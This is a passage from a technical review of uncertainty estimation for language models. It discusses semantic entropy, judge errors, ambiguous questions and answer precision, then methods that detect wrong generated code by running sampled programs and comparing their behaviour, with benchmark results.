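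How often judges make these errors depends on the answers. Matta and colleagues cite an audit in which a model judge clustered answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, and most of its errors were false splits of long-winded refusals. Kuhn and colleagues tested their entailment model on 300 hand-labelled cases from each dataset and found that it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and about 95% accurate on CoQA. But grouping the answers to one question takes many comparisons. If each of the 12 comparisons in the Canberra example had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, the chance of all 12 being right would be only 40%. Errors are probably concentrated in a few awkward questions, so the share of groupings with no errors may be higher.

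Sampling temperature also affects the judge's accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the judge's accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%.

### When the order of the answers matters

Another problem appears when answer A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Suppose a model answers "When did *On the Origin of Species* appear?" ten times, giving 1859 four times, the nineteenth century three times and 1871 three times. A lenient judge might match any two answers that could both be true. It would match "the nineteenth century" with either year, but not the two years with each other.

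The usual algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing class, so the result depends on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Classes | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859 | 1859 and nineteenth century; 1871 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 1871 | 1871 and nineteenth century; 1859 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Nineteenth century | all ten answers | 1.0 | 0 |

Kuhn and colleagues knew about this but wrote that it did not pose a "noticeable problem" in practice, because equivalence usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs. That is plausible for their data, which were mostly short answers to trivia and reading questions, but less reassuring for dates, quantities and longer explanations, where answers can overlap without meaning the same thing.

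*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) takes candidates in order of probability, starting with the highest, and compares each later one with the most probable member of every class. In the example, this would always give the first row if the most probable answer is 1859. The result no longer depends on chance, but the method still assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. To check for false merges, the paper counts the questions on which one class contains both an answer that matches the reference and an answer that does not.

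Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, treats the judge's verdicts as noisy. The judge matches two answers with probability p if they have the same meaning, and with a different probability q if they don't. Liu collects a verdict on every pair and applies spectral clustering, which finds groups with many matches inside them and few between them. Six Canberra answers form 15 pairs, so if one pair fails to match, the other 14 still keep all six in one group. The usual algorithm would leave an answer out of the class if the failed pair included the first member of the class.

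Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the entropy due to clustering shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n texts. But the proof assumes that true classes exist and that the judge makes random errors in identifying them. In the example with the dates, the judge would give the same verdicts every time, and no division into classes agrees with all of them. Collecting more verdicts won't help, because the vague answer causes the conflict.

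### Separating the comparison from the summary

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have worked on the wrong half of the problem. They write methods such as semantic entropy as

U = F(S), where Sᵢⱼ = s(answer i, answer j | question)

The operator s compares two answers, and the aggregator F turns the table of comparisons, S, into one uncertainty score. Most new methods change F and take s from a model built for another purpose.

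To see how these borrowed operators fail, they built pairs of answers from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Most tests used 1,000 pairs, and the one on hidden states used 491, according to the appendix. The table gives average similarities, with those of the operator they trained in the last column:

| Pair | Correct verdict | Borrowed operator | Its score | Trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
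| Correct answer, and a copy with the key fact changed | different | sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answer with the same last four words | different | hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | same | entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence, and the bare reference answer | same | entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence, and the bare reference answer | same | sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

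A sentence encoder turns a text into an embedding. Contradictory answers score 0.91 with the encoder, while equivalent answers in the last row average only 0.36, so a single threshold cannot handle both kinds of pair. The entailment model's score of 0.29 is easier to defend, because entailment is a stricter relation than giving the same answer to a question. In one example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. Both answer "Who wrote it?", but the longer answer doesn't follow from the shorter one.

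The replacement is a sentence encoder that reads the question together with one answer. To train it, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions, and Qwen2.5 32B marked them right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example has two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer, w, to the same question:

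loss = max(0, similarity(a, w) − similarity(a, b) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the two right answers are at least 0.2 closer to each other than a right answer is to the wrong one. Because all three answers share a topic and often a sentence structure, the encoder has to rely on the factual difference to tell the wrong one apart. The benefit was much smaller when the wrong answers came from other questions.

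They then tested six models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, three on text questions (Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3.5 mini and Mistral 7B) and three on questions about images. With three datasets for each model, this gives 18 combinations. The table shows the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

| Aggregator | Borrowed operator | Trained operator |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, likelihood weights | 0.610 | 0.726 |
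| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat version | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the similarity table | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and the trained operator did better in 120 of 126 comparisons. It took about 0.03 seconds per question instead of more than a second, because it processes each answer once rather than once per pair.

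The results support the claim that the operator is the weaker part. The choice of aggregator changes the AUROC by up to 0.07 with borrowed operators, but it changes it by only 0.035 with the trained one. Even that smaller gap may come largely from the threshold for putting two answers in one class. The AUROC of count-based semantic entropy rose from 0.724 to 0.751 when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.7. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 to avoid tuning on their test data.

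The size of the gain is partly due to the set-up, though. The prompts don't limit the length or form of answers, and entailment models handle answers of mixed length badly. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy with entailment had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The borrowed operators do better in other set-ups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaces entailment with clusters of embeddings and reports only limited losses. Its method chooses the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are, which may be why it works without a fixed threshold.

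### Do all correct answers belong to one class?

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning, as Hoche and colleagues acknowledge. This is true of "Paris" and "It's Paris", but correct answers often differ in meaning. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) examines 493 answers that people accepted although they did not match the reference. "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both correct answers to the question of where the Citrus Bowl takes place, but they don't mean the same thing.

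When the assumption fails, training pulls together answers with different meanings because both are right. In the Darwin example, a tolerant grader would accept "1859" and "the nineteenth century" and reject "1871". The encoder would then learn to match "the nineteenth century" with "1859" but not with "1871", a difference that depends on when the book came out rather than on what the words mean.

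Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns equivalence rather than truth, since it never receives a correctness label as input. As evidence, they show that two ways of saying the capital of France is Madrid get a similarity of 0.98, as high as two ways of saying it is Paris. But this is one pair with nearly identical wording. A harder test would use two different correct answers, or two different wrong ones, which never appear together in a training example.

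The higher AUROC doesn't show that the encoder groups answers by meaning, because an encoder that grouped correct answers regardless of meaning would also detect errors well. This may not matter for ranking outputs, but if the encoder groups correct answers with different meanings, a class's share of the outputs is no longer the probability of one meaning.

### The question and the precision it needs

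As with "12" and "twelve", whether two answers are the same depends on the question. "1859" and "the nineteenth century" are equally good answers to "In which century did the book appear?" but different answers to "In which year?" *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* had already noted in 2000 that 1799, the eighteenth century and the second millennium are all correct answers to when George Washington died, but that only the first, and possibly the second, is useful.

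Even so, including the question raised the mean AUROC of Hoche and colleagues' trained operator only slightly, from 0.742 to 0.759. McCabe and colleagues found that an entailment model that wasn't given the question agreed with human grouping about as well as a model judge did. Most questions in these collections probably ask for one kind of fact at an obvious level of detail, so the answer alone usually shows what the question was about.

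Differences in precision also explain why the order of the dates matters. "1859" implies "the nineteenth century", but the reverse is not true. Answers at different levels of detail are nested, so they don't form separate classes. One solution is to name the proposition first and then count the answers that imply it. Of the ten answers, four imply 1859, three imply 1871 and all ten imply the nineteenth century, so the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 1.0 regardless of the order of the answers. The shares needn't sum to 1, because the propositions are not all mutually exclusive.

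Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use this idea to choose how precise an answer should be. In their example, sampled dates for Einstein's birth disagree on the day and month but share the year 1879. For each question about a person's birth or death, they drew 20 answers and took the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. They then trained the model to give that value directly or, if the answers shared too little, to say it didn't know.

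Vaguer answers are easier to get right, so Ellinger and Groh also scored how much each answer tells the reader. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct date scores according to how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

score = ln(1,000 / years left open) / ln(1,000 / (1/365))

A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18, while a wrong answer loses 1. If a model is right about the day half the time and about the year 90% of the time, it averages 0 by giving the day and 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.39 by giving the year. On questions about dates, training raised this score for all four models, from LFM2.5 1.2B to Gemma 4 31B.

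A general similarity score is a poor substitute for checking what an answer implies. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) compared answers with a precise reference using BLEURT, a model that scores similarity of meaning. On average, correct but less precise answers scored about the same as wrong ones.

### When several answers are acceptable

A model may also give different answers without making a mistake when a question has several right answers, as with the pieces by Beethoven, or several meanings.

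Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?" Suppose four of ten sampled answers describe a fruit, three a day in the calendar, two a romantic meeting and one is nonsense. The entropy is 1.28, the same as for the capital of Australia after the first false split, and no better grouping would lower it. Yet nine of the ten answers are acceptable. Ilia and Aziz propose reporting that share:

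probability of an adequate answer ≈ (number of sampled answers that a classifier accepts) / (number of sampled answers)

The share of answers that an automatic classifier accepts predicted correctness better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. The tests used OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, which are now very old, on ambiguous and clear questions about a passage, ambiguous trivia questions, and next-word prediction. On 50 ambiguous questions, semantic entropy still did worse when people grouped the answers by meaning. Its weakness is therefore that it treats variety as a sign of error, and a perfect judge of meaning would not fix that.

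Part of the advantage probably comes from the classifier, however. For questions about a passage, the classifier was Mistral Nemo, a newer model than OPT, and it could reject wrong answers that OPT repeated every time. Ilia and Aziz give this as the likely reason their score also did better on questions with only one reading. Like semantic entropy, the score describes the question, not the returned answer, so in the example it is 0.9 even if the system returns the nonsense.

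In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unclear and open questions more directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with too little context to answer. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. To evaluate each score, they rejected the most uncertain answers first and tracked the quality of the rest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 a random one.

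| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores got worse, so the problem isn't limited to methods that group answers. For the unclear questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

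A more ambitious approach is to separate doubt about the question from doubt about the answer. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide the total entropy into three parts:

total = residual uncertainty once the question is clear + specification uncertainty + disagreement between models

Specification uncertainty is the amount by which knowing the user's intended question should reduce the entropy. Suppose a user asks "Who won the race?" when there were two races. If the model is certain that Ana won one and Bea the other, and both readings are equally likely, the total entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and all of it is specification uncertainty. If there was only one race and the model is evenly split between Ana and Bea, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is residual, meaning it remains even when the intended question is known.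 Asking the user for clarification would help only in the first case.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five possible clarifications of each input, and an ensemble of smaller models answered the clarified versions. These answers were used to estimate the parts. For an ensemble built from Gemma E2B, specification uncertainty detected passages with missing information with an AUROC of 0.78, and ambiguous trivia questions with 0.66. The ensemble's total entropy on the original inputs scored 0.73 on the passages and 0.50 on the trivia questions.

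The clarifications didn't help much in predicting wrong answers to clear questions. Total entropy on the original questions had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.84, compared with 0.73 and 0.81 for the residual part, and it scored higher for all three ensembles on both datasets. Splitting the entropy is therefore useful for deciding when to ask the user a question, but it doesn't improve error detection.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) concludes that a signal of ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty, although its trained models need questions that people have labelled as ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for measuring ambiguity from the possible readings alone, without generating answers. If Ana won both races, "Who won the race?" is still ambiguous, but both readings have the same answer, so comparing answers wouldn't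 reveal the ambiguity. Measuring from readings is better for estimating whether a question is ambiguous, while comparing answers is better for estimating whether the ambiguity would change the answer.

### Graded similarity and its price

One response to the errors that sharp boundaries between classes can cause is to use graded similarities instead. The simplest graded method in the study by Hoche and colleagues computes the eigenvalues of S, the table of similarities between n answers, divides them by n and takes the entropy of the result. When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form proper classes, the nonzero eigenvalues are the class sizes. The answers about Australia form classes of six, three and one, so the score is 0.90, the same as the count-based semantic entropy.

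The difference appears with similarities in between. For two answers with similarity s, the two shares are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

| Similarity | Graded entropy | Entropy with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A tiny change around the threshold moves the hard score by 0.69 and the graded score by only about 0.01.

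Kernel language entropy is a more elaborate version. It treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and spreads a quantity along those links as heat does. It then takes the entropy of the resulting table. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes the method's advantage as capturing both the spread within clusters and the distance between them. Semantic density, the third row in the results of Goloburda and colleagues, instead gives a single answer a higher score when probable samples are close to it in meaning.

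However, these scores are no longer probabilities of anything. If the judge gives every pair of 20 answers a similarity of 1, the heat version of kernel language entropy is 0.32, not 0, at the setting that Hoche and colleagues used. Or suppose an answer has a similarity of 1 to four of ten samples, 0.5 to three and 0 to the other three. The average is 0.55, but no yes-or-no event should happen in 55% of such cases. A class probability of 0.55 is at least an estimate that a new sample will fall into the class 55% of the time.

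The one exception is when the judge has been calibrated so that, for example, people would call half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 equivalent. In that case, 0.55 is the expected share of equivalent samples.

Graded scores usually need recalibration against correctness before anyone can measure their calibration. Hoche and colleagues fitted a recalibration function for every method before computing ECE. For the heat version of kernel language entropy, the trained operator's better comparisons improved the ranking, raising the mean AUROC by 0.08. They made the resulting probabilities only slightly more accurate, with the average ECE over the six datasets falling from 0.146 to 0.142.

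### Long answers

Grouping whole answers is almost useless for long texts such as biographies, so the individual claims become the events, each with its own confidence.

Confidence in individual claims does not determine the probability that the whole text is correct. If a biography has ten claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, we expect nine true claims. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the claims are independent. If they are not, it can be anything from 0 to 0.9. It would be 0.9 if the claims were either all true or all false, for example because the only possible error is confusing two people with the same name.

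Counting support for a claim also requires deciding how to treat samples that don't address it. Suppose that five of ten sampled biographies say Einstein was born in 1879, one says 1878 and four don't mention the year. The share for 1879 is 0.5 if we count those four against the claim and 0.83 if we leave them out. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this choice by turning each claim into questions and sampling new answers to them, so that every sample addresses the claim.

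Precision is a problem at this level too. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares answers to the same questions asked alone and in longer requests. Its grading rules accept claims that contain more or less than the reference, and claims that are vague but correct. With these rules, a model judge was about 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. But a claim that passes as "correct vagueness" may still be too imprecise for the reader. Ellinger and Groh cite two recent methods that deliberately replace claims with too little support in a long text with less precise ones, and keep the rest of the text.

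## Grouping programs by what they do when run

Deciding whether two texts mean the same thing takes judgement, but a computer can run two programs and compare the results. This helps because programs that look alike can do opposite things. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions that differ in little more than a comparison sign, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. They score as nearly identical on a measure of textual similarity, and the embedding model CodeBERT places them close together, but running them on the list [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and 1.

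### From samples to behaviour classes

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several programs from the model for the same request.
2. Choose a set of inputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record the output, or the type of error if the program crashes.
4. Put programs with identical lists of results into one behaviour class.

Nobody needs to know the right outputs. As with meanings, the share of the samples in a class estimates its class probability.

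Suppose the request is to return the largest number in a list, and ten samples contain three different Python programs. Program A appears five times and calls the built-in function max. Program B appears three times and goes through the list, keeping the largest number so far, starting from 0. Program C appears twice and sorts the list, then takes the last item.

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
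| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [−4, −2] | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| [] (empty list) | ValueError | 0 | IndexError |

With only the first two inputs, all ten programs form one class. Adding the third input separates B, with a share of 0.3, from A and C, which together have a share of 0.7. With all four inputs, A, B and C form separate classes with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The third input reveals a bug in B. The fourth separates A from C only because they crash with different errors on an empty list, which the request doesn't mention. If nobody will pass an empty list to the function, this is a false split. Confidence in A could therefore be 1.0, 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the inputs and on how crashes count.

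Grouping programs by identical lists of results has one advantage over grouping them with an entailment model. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so the order in which the programs are compared doesn't affect the groups. This assumes that each program gives the same result every time, which may not be true of programs that use random numbers or the current time.

Researchers often produce the inputs by fuzzing, which means randomly changing a few valid inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or duplicating an item in a list. Fuzzing takes little compute, but it may produce inputs that the request was never meant to cover.

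### Searching for a difference

In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) compare programs using symbolic execution rather than inputs chosen in advance. Symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol such as n instead of a concrete value and records the conditions that lead to each result. For a list that contains only n, program A returns n, while program B returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. A solver then searches for a value of n that makes the results differ, and here any negative number does. This method can find differences that a fixed set of inputs would miss.

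A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so the search follows them only to a certain depth. Sharma and David also stopped each comparison after ten seconds and counted the two programs as equivalent if the tool had found no difference by then. Programs that behave differently can therefore end up in the same group when the comparison is slow.

This can get worse because the algorithm also puts P, Q and R into one class whenever P matches Q and Q matches R. If the tool times out on P and Q and again on Q and R, both pairs count as matches, so P and R end up in the same class even if the tool has found an input on which they differ.

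Sharma and David illustrate the weakness of string probabilities with a request to count the passengers over 60 in a list of 15-character records, where the 12th and 13th characters give the age. Three programs from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are correct and equivalent, with log-probabilities of −585, −582 and −624. Three programs from codegen-6B-mono read digits of the phone number as the age, and one of these has a log-probability of −443, which makes it about 10⁶⁰ times as probable as the most probable correct program. Because the numbers come from two different models, the example shows only that string probabilities from different models are a poor guide to which program is correct. It doesn't show that either model assigns a higher probability to a wrong program than to a correct one.

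The paper's entropy formula has much the same error as the one Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023. It adds up −log P over the classes without weighting each term by P. The three wrong programs behave differently, so each has its own class. The paper gives these classes probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, calculates an entropy of 7.4 using base-10 logarithms, and concludes that codegen-6B-mono is very uncertain here. With the weights, the entropy is 0.005 nats, or almost no uncertainty.

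The error matters less in a second version of the method, which gives every sampled program the same weight. With five programs, the printed formula and the true entropy are both 0 when all the programs agree and highest when all differ. But they can rank the splits in between differently. In nats, the printed formula gives 1.83 for a 4–1 split and 1.43 for a 3–2 split, while the true entropies are 0.50 and 0.67.

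Sharma and David tested their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, with five programs per problem. On the easy problems, the scores for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct correlated with the share of tests passed at −0.56 using length-normalised probabilities and −0.51 using equal weights. Grouping the programs with an entailment model gave a correlation of only −0.04. For codegen-6B-mono, the corresponding correlations for the two scores were −0.24 and −0.31.

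They then used the scores to decide when to withhold a program. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a program counted as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests. Wrong programs far outnumbered correct ones, so they removed some of the wrong ones at random before choosing a threshold. The decision to show or withhold a program was right in 81.2% of cases with length-normalised probabilities and 77.8% with equal weights, compared with 36.5% with string probability.

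The paper also reports that the system showed a wrong program in only 0.01% of cases, or 0.02% according to the introduction. These percentages are hard to believe, because a single mistake on the benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12%. The table probably gives a fraction, so 0.01 means 1%. The outcomes in each row would then add up to 99.7% and 99.1%, close to 100%. A rate of 1% would still be low, but the system also withheld many correct programs (17.5% of all cases in the better version).

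### What disagreement proves

The scores so far are heuristics, with no guarantee about correctness. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove that disagreement sets a minimum on how often a model is wrong. For a given request, they draw programs from the model and inputs from a distribution meant to represent normal use, and define two probabilities:

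- The error E is the probability that a random program gives the wrong output on a random input.
- The incoherence I is the probability that two independently drawn programs give different outputs on a random input.

The theorem states that I ≤ 2E. The proof is short:

1. Each input has one correct output. If both programs return it, they agree. So whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
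2. The probability that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong.
3. Both programs come from the same distribution, so each is wrong with probability E. The sum is 2E.

The theorem implies that the error is at least half the incoherence. On the input [−4, −2], 70% of the programs in the earlier example return −2 and 30% return 0. Two random programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error must be at least 0.21. The correct output is −2, so the error is 0.30. If 0 were the correct output, the incoherence would be the same but the error would be 0.70. Zero incoherence doesn't prove that the programs are correct, because if they all returned 0 when the correct output was −2, the incoherence would be 0 and the error would be 1.

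The first step of the proof fails when an input has several correct outputs. Suppose the request is to return any prime factor of a number. For 12, both 2 and 3 are correct. If half the programs return 2 and half return 3, the incoherence is 0.5 even though the error is 0. The guarantee against false alarms therefore holds only for requests that have only one correct output for each input.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs and 1,000 fuzzed inputs per task. Among tasks where the programs produced at least one error, they also disagreed at least once in an average of 69% of tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. The paper sometimes describes this as detecting two thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages refer to tasks. They report no false alarms, which follows from the theorem because the experiments treat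 the reference program's output as the only correct one.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Detected, MBPP | Detected, HumanEval | Mean error, HumanEval | Mean error at zero incoherence, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
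| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, agreement among the sampled programs barely changes the expected error. DeepSeek R1 makes about as many errors, but its programs disagree more often when they are wrong, so agreement is much more informative. How well the method works depends on whether a model repeats its mistakes as well as how many it makes.

On MBPP, the mean error across all 16 models fell from 30% to 19% when the programs fully agreed. That is still high for simple tasks. Some of the error may come from unclear descriptions, a risk Valentin and colleagues mention, or from fuzzed inputs for which the description doesn't define an output.

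Sampling more programs improved error detection more than adding inputs did. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate rose from 40% with 2 programs to 72% with 10 and 81% with 50. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. A higher temperature also made errors easier to detect, because the programs varied more.

Enough agreement can show that incoherence is low. If each of 299 trials runs two new programs on a new input and their outputs never differ, the incoherence is at most 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. However, this puts no upper limit on the error.

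### Measuring how far apart two behaviours are

Entropy over behaviour classes treats two programs that differ on one input the same as two that differ on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead computes a distance between classes. Each input gets a score of 0 if the outputs are the same and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, the score is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. The distance is the average score over the inputs.

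In the three-program example, A and B differ fully on two of the four inputs, so their distance is 0.5. A and C differ only in their error on the empty list, so their distance is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The distance between B and C is also 0.5.

He and colleagues use these distances in two scores. The first multiplies the distance between each pair of classes by both class shares and adds up the results:

global score = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.125

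The second score applies to the program that the user receives. It adds up the distances from that program's class to the others, each multiplied by the share of the other class:

| Program shown | Anchored score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.19 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, so the program with the bug gets the worst score. The split between A and C is probably false, but it adds only 0.04 to A's score.

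On LiveCodeBench, with ten programs and ten inputs per task, the scores had these AUROCs for predicting whether the first program passes all the tests:

| Model | Anchored score | Global score | Incoherence | Semantic entropy, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.534 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.688 | 0.639 |
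| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 0.687 |

Graded distance is a doubtful explanation for the improvement, though it is the one He and colleagues give. Incoherence, as Valentin and colleagues define it, already depends on the share of inputs on which programs differ. Apart from the penalties for crashes, it is exactly twice the global score. In the example, incoherence is 0.26 and the global score is 0.125. Two nearly proportional scores should rank tasks almost identically, so the gap between 0.826 and 0.534 probably comes from how the researchers ran the two methods. The penalties for crashes are unlikely to explain it, since fitting them to the data changed the AUROC of the anchored score by about 0.01 at most.

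A table on time limits in their appendix also suggests that grading the distances between programs adds little. It includes an entropy score, "SE", with an AUROC of 0.824 for GPT-4o-mini. This is presumably the entropy over behaviour classes, because it changes with the time allowed for running the programs. If so, replacing the model judge with execution raises AUROC from 0.607 to 0.824. Grading then adds 0.002, and anchoring the score to the program shown adds another 0.018.

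Their own case study fits this reading. One task is to replace every digit of a number with its largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555. Eight of the ten programs agree, and the other two differ only in crashing on the negative numbers that the fuzzer produced. The eight programs turn −12 into 222, which isn't clearly better than an error. In another task, about pouring water between a glass and a mug, the programs again split 8–2, but the two classes differ on every input and both are wrong. Entropy is 0.50 in both cases, while the anchored score is 0.02 for the first task and 0.80 for the second. The program shown to the user belongs to the class of eight in the first task and to the class of two in the second. The fraction of programs in its class, 0.8 against 0.2, therefore separates the two cases without any measure of distance.

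Anchoring can also give worse results if the program shown is unusual for the model. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the global score did slightly better than the anchored one (0.778 versus 0.769).

The results also depend on where the inputs come from. By default, the fuzzer started from the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user with a new request wouldn't have. When it instead generated inputs from the function's signature and the prompt, the anchored AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787.

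He and colleagues also tried a threshold meant to let through at most 5% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong programs. On tasks not used to set the threshold, 6.4% of the wrong programs got through.

BigCodeBench is harder because its tasks use software libraries and often allow several valid outputs, so comparing exact outputs would split correct programs into different classes. He and colleagues therefore grouped programs by which conditions from the specification their outputs meet. For the prime-factor request, the conditions might be that the output is prime and divides the number, so a program that returns 2 for 12 would share a class with one that returns 3. With this grouping, the anchored score had an AUROC of 0.668 for GPT-4o-mini, which is better than guessing but well below the result on LiveCodeBench. The method also requires someone to first turn the request into conditions that a program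 can check.

### Execution compared with other ways of grouping

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared five ways of grouping programs from LiveCodeBench: entailment, distance between embeddings, similarity of text and structure, symbolic execution, and running the programs on generated inputs. They computed semantic entropy from each grouping and measured how strongly it correlated with the share of hidden tests passed. Running the programs gave the strongest correlation for all four models in this comparison.

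On these contest problems, symbolic execution did much worse than running the programs on a modest set of concrete inputs, even with 30 seconds per pair instead of ten. In principle it examines far more inputs, but unless someone specifies which are allowed, it may explore impossible ones, such as a negative length for a list. It also often ran out of time on complex programs, and those pairs then counted as equivalent.

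When programs were grouped by execution, the correlation between entropy and tests passed was between −0.60 and −0.74 for seven models, from GLM4-9B to gpt-oss-120B. An entropy based on token probabilities had correlations from −0.43 to +0.27, so for some models higher entropy went with more tests passed. Ren and colleagues also found that grouping by execution did better than grouping by textual similarity or embeddings, across eight models and four kinds of task: completing, writing, repairing and translating code.

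Running programs does not help when they all share a mistake. Wei and colleagues drew six programs per problem from GLM4-9B and from Qwen3-8B and looked at easy problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. At least five programs showed the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure was 6%. Part of this drop is due to the mixing itself, because five programs in the mixed group can match only if both models make the same mistake.

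Mixing models improved the correlation unevenly. Mixing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B gave a correlation of −0.740, which was stronger than Qwen3-8B alone (−0.674) but barely stronger than GLM4-9B alone (−0.737). Mixing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave −0.712, stronger than either model alone (−0.596 and −0.668). Adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B made almost no difference.

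Adding a second model helped more clearly when entropy was used to decide which programs to accept. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong programs, entropy from Qwen3-8B alone let through 40% of the correct ones, and mixing in GLM4-9B raised this to 72%. For gpt-oss-20B, adding the second model raised the share from 41% to 60%.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Sorting programs into behaviour classes requires only inputs, but a test needs both an input and an expected output. A model can write both. In *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a model writes one program and ten tests for the same request, and the confidence score is the share of those tests that the program passes. The official tests, which the model never receives, determine whether the program is correct.

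The table gives the average AUROC over four sets of Python problems. The last column uses the five most uncertain tokens in the program.

| Model | Self-written tests | Symbolic execution | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.763 | 0.697 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.745 | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.738 | 0.568 | 0.688 |
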